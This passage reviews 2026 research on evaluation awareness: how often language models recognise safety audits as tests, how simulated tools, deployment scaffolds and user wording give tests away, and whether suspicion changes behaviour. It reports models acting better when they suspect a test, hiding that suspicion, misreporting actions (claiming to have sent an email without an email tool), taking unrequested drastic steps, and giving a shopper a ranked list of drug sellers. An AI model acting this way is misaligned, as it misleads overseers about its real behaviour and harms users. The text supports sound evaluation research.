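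The models were much better at recognising a test when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, and they often cited the high stakes as their reason. Souly and colleagues note that this suspicion need not make a test unrepresentative. If a company really used the model for such work, the same task would presumably make it just as suspicious.

Some of the sabotage tests had no simulated user. The model received a task and worked alone, while the simulator supplied only tool output and a fixed notification if the model stopped. Models mentioned the possibility of a test about as often in these runs as in those with a simulated user, which suggests that the way the user wrote was not a major reason they mentioned it. The comparison is rough because the models still received written instructions at the start.

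*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models, which recognised simulations more easily. The researchers used Petri, in which an auditor model writes the system prompt, user messages and tool outputs for the model being tested. At each step, a copy of the tested model criticised the auditor's draft, the auditor revised it, and the copy chose the most realistic version. They then showed the tested model a finished audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic.

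Sonnet 4.6 mistook the audit for the real conversation 26% of the time, up from 10% for ordinary audits, and Opus 4.8 did so 7% of the time, up from 2%. If the audits were indistinguishable from real use, the rate would be 50%. Half of the real conversations came from WildChat, so they were from a different period than the audits and a different assistant had replied. Either difference may have made the audits easier to spot.

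The revisions could change the user's wording, the scenario and the tools' output together, so it's unclear which of these caused the improvement. A further experiment removed the user's wording as a clue. The researchers began each of 50 audits with the first message of a real Claude Code session, and cut off both the audit and the real session before the user wrote again. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still mistook the audit for the real session less than 20% of the time, even with the more effective of the two methods the researchers tried for making audits realistic. The models must have relied on something else, most likely the simulated tool output.

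Souly and colleagues, by contrast, got near-chance results. Newer models may be better at spotting simulated tools, but the studies also used different simulators, and the institute modelled its own closely on Claude Code.

The other method was to run the tested model inside the real software of a coding agent, with its real system prompt and tool definitions. The auditor still wrote the user's messages. On coding audits, this raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8's rose only from 2% to 3%, which could be chance. Revising the auditor's drafts made models mention tests less often, but this method did not. An audit can therefore become harder for a model to recognise when asked about it, without the model becoming less likely to mention a test.

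Ahlqvist and colleagues also report, in an appendix, that models which mentioned a test unprompted never said that an AI might be playing the user. This comes from early runs with Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, using 13 scenarios that reliably made models suspicious. The researchers had tried telling the model that selected drafts to consider whether the user was simulated, but they dropped this instruction because leaving it out seemed to do no harm. The observation is informal and covers only two models. A model might also notice that a user sounds odd and say only that the situation seems contrived.

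### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

The types of misbehaviour also changed in the more realistic audits. Among nearly 150 audits of each model, the number in which Sonnet 4.6 clearly went along with something harmful that looked legitimate rose from 4 to 19. For Opus 4.8, the number with clear misreporting or similar faults in long tasks, such as claiming to have sent an email without having an email tool, rose from 5 to 14. The number in which GPT-5.5 clearly took drastic steps that nobody had requested fell from 13 to 5.

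In one scenario, the tested model was a shopping assistant for an illegal drug marketplace. In the ordinary audit, the system prompt made this explicit and the user simply asked for MDMA. Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the realistic version, the system prompt looked like one for an ordinary online shop, and the user wrote like a customer ("only want vendors w solid reviews"). Sonnet 4.6 returned a ranked list of sellers, then wrote one turn later that it should have stopped. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 refused in both versions.

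Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that evaluation awareness can make audits underestimate misbehaviour. But recognising the test may not be the only reason Sonnet 4.6 behaved well in the less realistic audits. The realistic audits also hid the harmful purpose better, built up to it more slowly and lasted longer. Sonnet 4.6 may have complied in them because the request looked more innocent, and it might do the same even if it knew it was in a test.

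*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested four models on the same prompts in six languages, changing only a note placed before each prompt. A note saying that the conversation was a scored AI safety evaluation raised refusals by 13.8 percentage points on harmful prompts and 3.9 points on harmless ones. A note saying only that replies were logged for service quality raised them by 2.5 and 0.4 points.

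Models can therefore behave differently when told about a test. The note also mentioned safety, so that reminder may have caused some of the increase. A customer's excessive politeness is a much weaker hint than an explicit announcement, and would probably have a much smaller effect.

Nayan and colleagues' results make the connection less clear. Averaged over 35 open models, compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when models were told in the prompt that a grader would assess the response, but it fell to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. A tendency to behave better in tests can't explain both falls. Models that were better at recognising tests were less affected by such statements, with a correlation of −0.79 that remained after the researchers controlled for model size. If recognition mainly drove these changes, those models should have changed more.

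Other evidence is also mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one study in which models' mentions of a test in their reasoning had little causal effect on their benchmark behaviour, and another in which such mentions made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), earlier researchers altered models' activations to strengthen or weaken test awareness and found effects that varied in size and direction.

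Test-like wording seems to have little effect on accuracy. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports that it made the open model GPT-OSS-20B write much longer reasoning but improved accuracy only modestly and inconsistently at best. The wording included requests for steps and headings like those of a marking scheme, so the model may have written more just because it was following instructions.

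### How much the user's wording contributes

None of these studies varies only how natural the user sounds and measures how often a model suspects a test, so nobody can yet say how much wording contributes. For coding agents, it probably contributes little. Models recognised recent audits as tests even when a real person had written the user's messages, and they failed to recognise some older simulations in which a model had written them. High stakes and simulated tools explain these results better than the user's style does.

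Wording could matter more in ordinary chat. A conversation without tools contains little besides the user's messages and the model's replies, so unnatural wording would be a larger share of the evidence that it is a test. In tests that use a benchmark format, the format would still be a stronger clue, since lettered answers are easier to detect than a slightly formal tone. But a simulated user's chatty, open-ended request has no such format, so style is most likely to be the deciding clue there.

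To measure the effect of the user's writing style, researchers could keep the scenario, system prompt and tools fixed, and replace a real user's messages with simulated ones that convey the same information. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a useful starting point, in which researchers continue real sessions and compare how realistic each continuation looks with how realistic the original session looked. The comparison matters because some real conversations also look like tests.

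Such an experiment should also look for suspicion that a model doesn't mention. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that could help, because it was trained to add a marker to its output when it infers a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. If the marker appeared more often with simulated messages than with real ones of the same content, wording would be the likely cause. The result would apply most directly to that model, so researchers would still have to check whether ordinary models behave differently with the two kinds of message.
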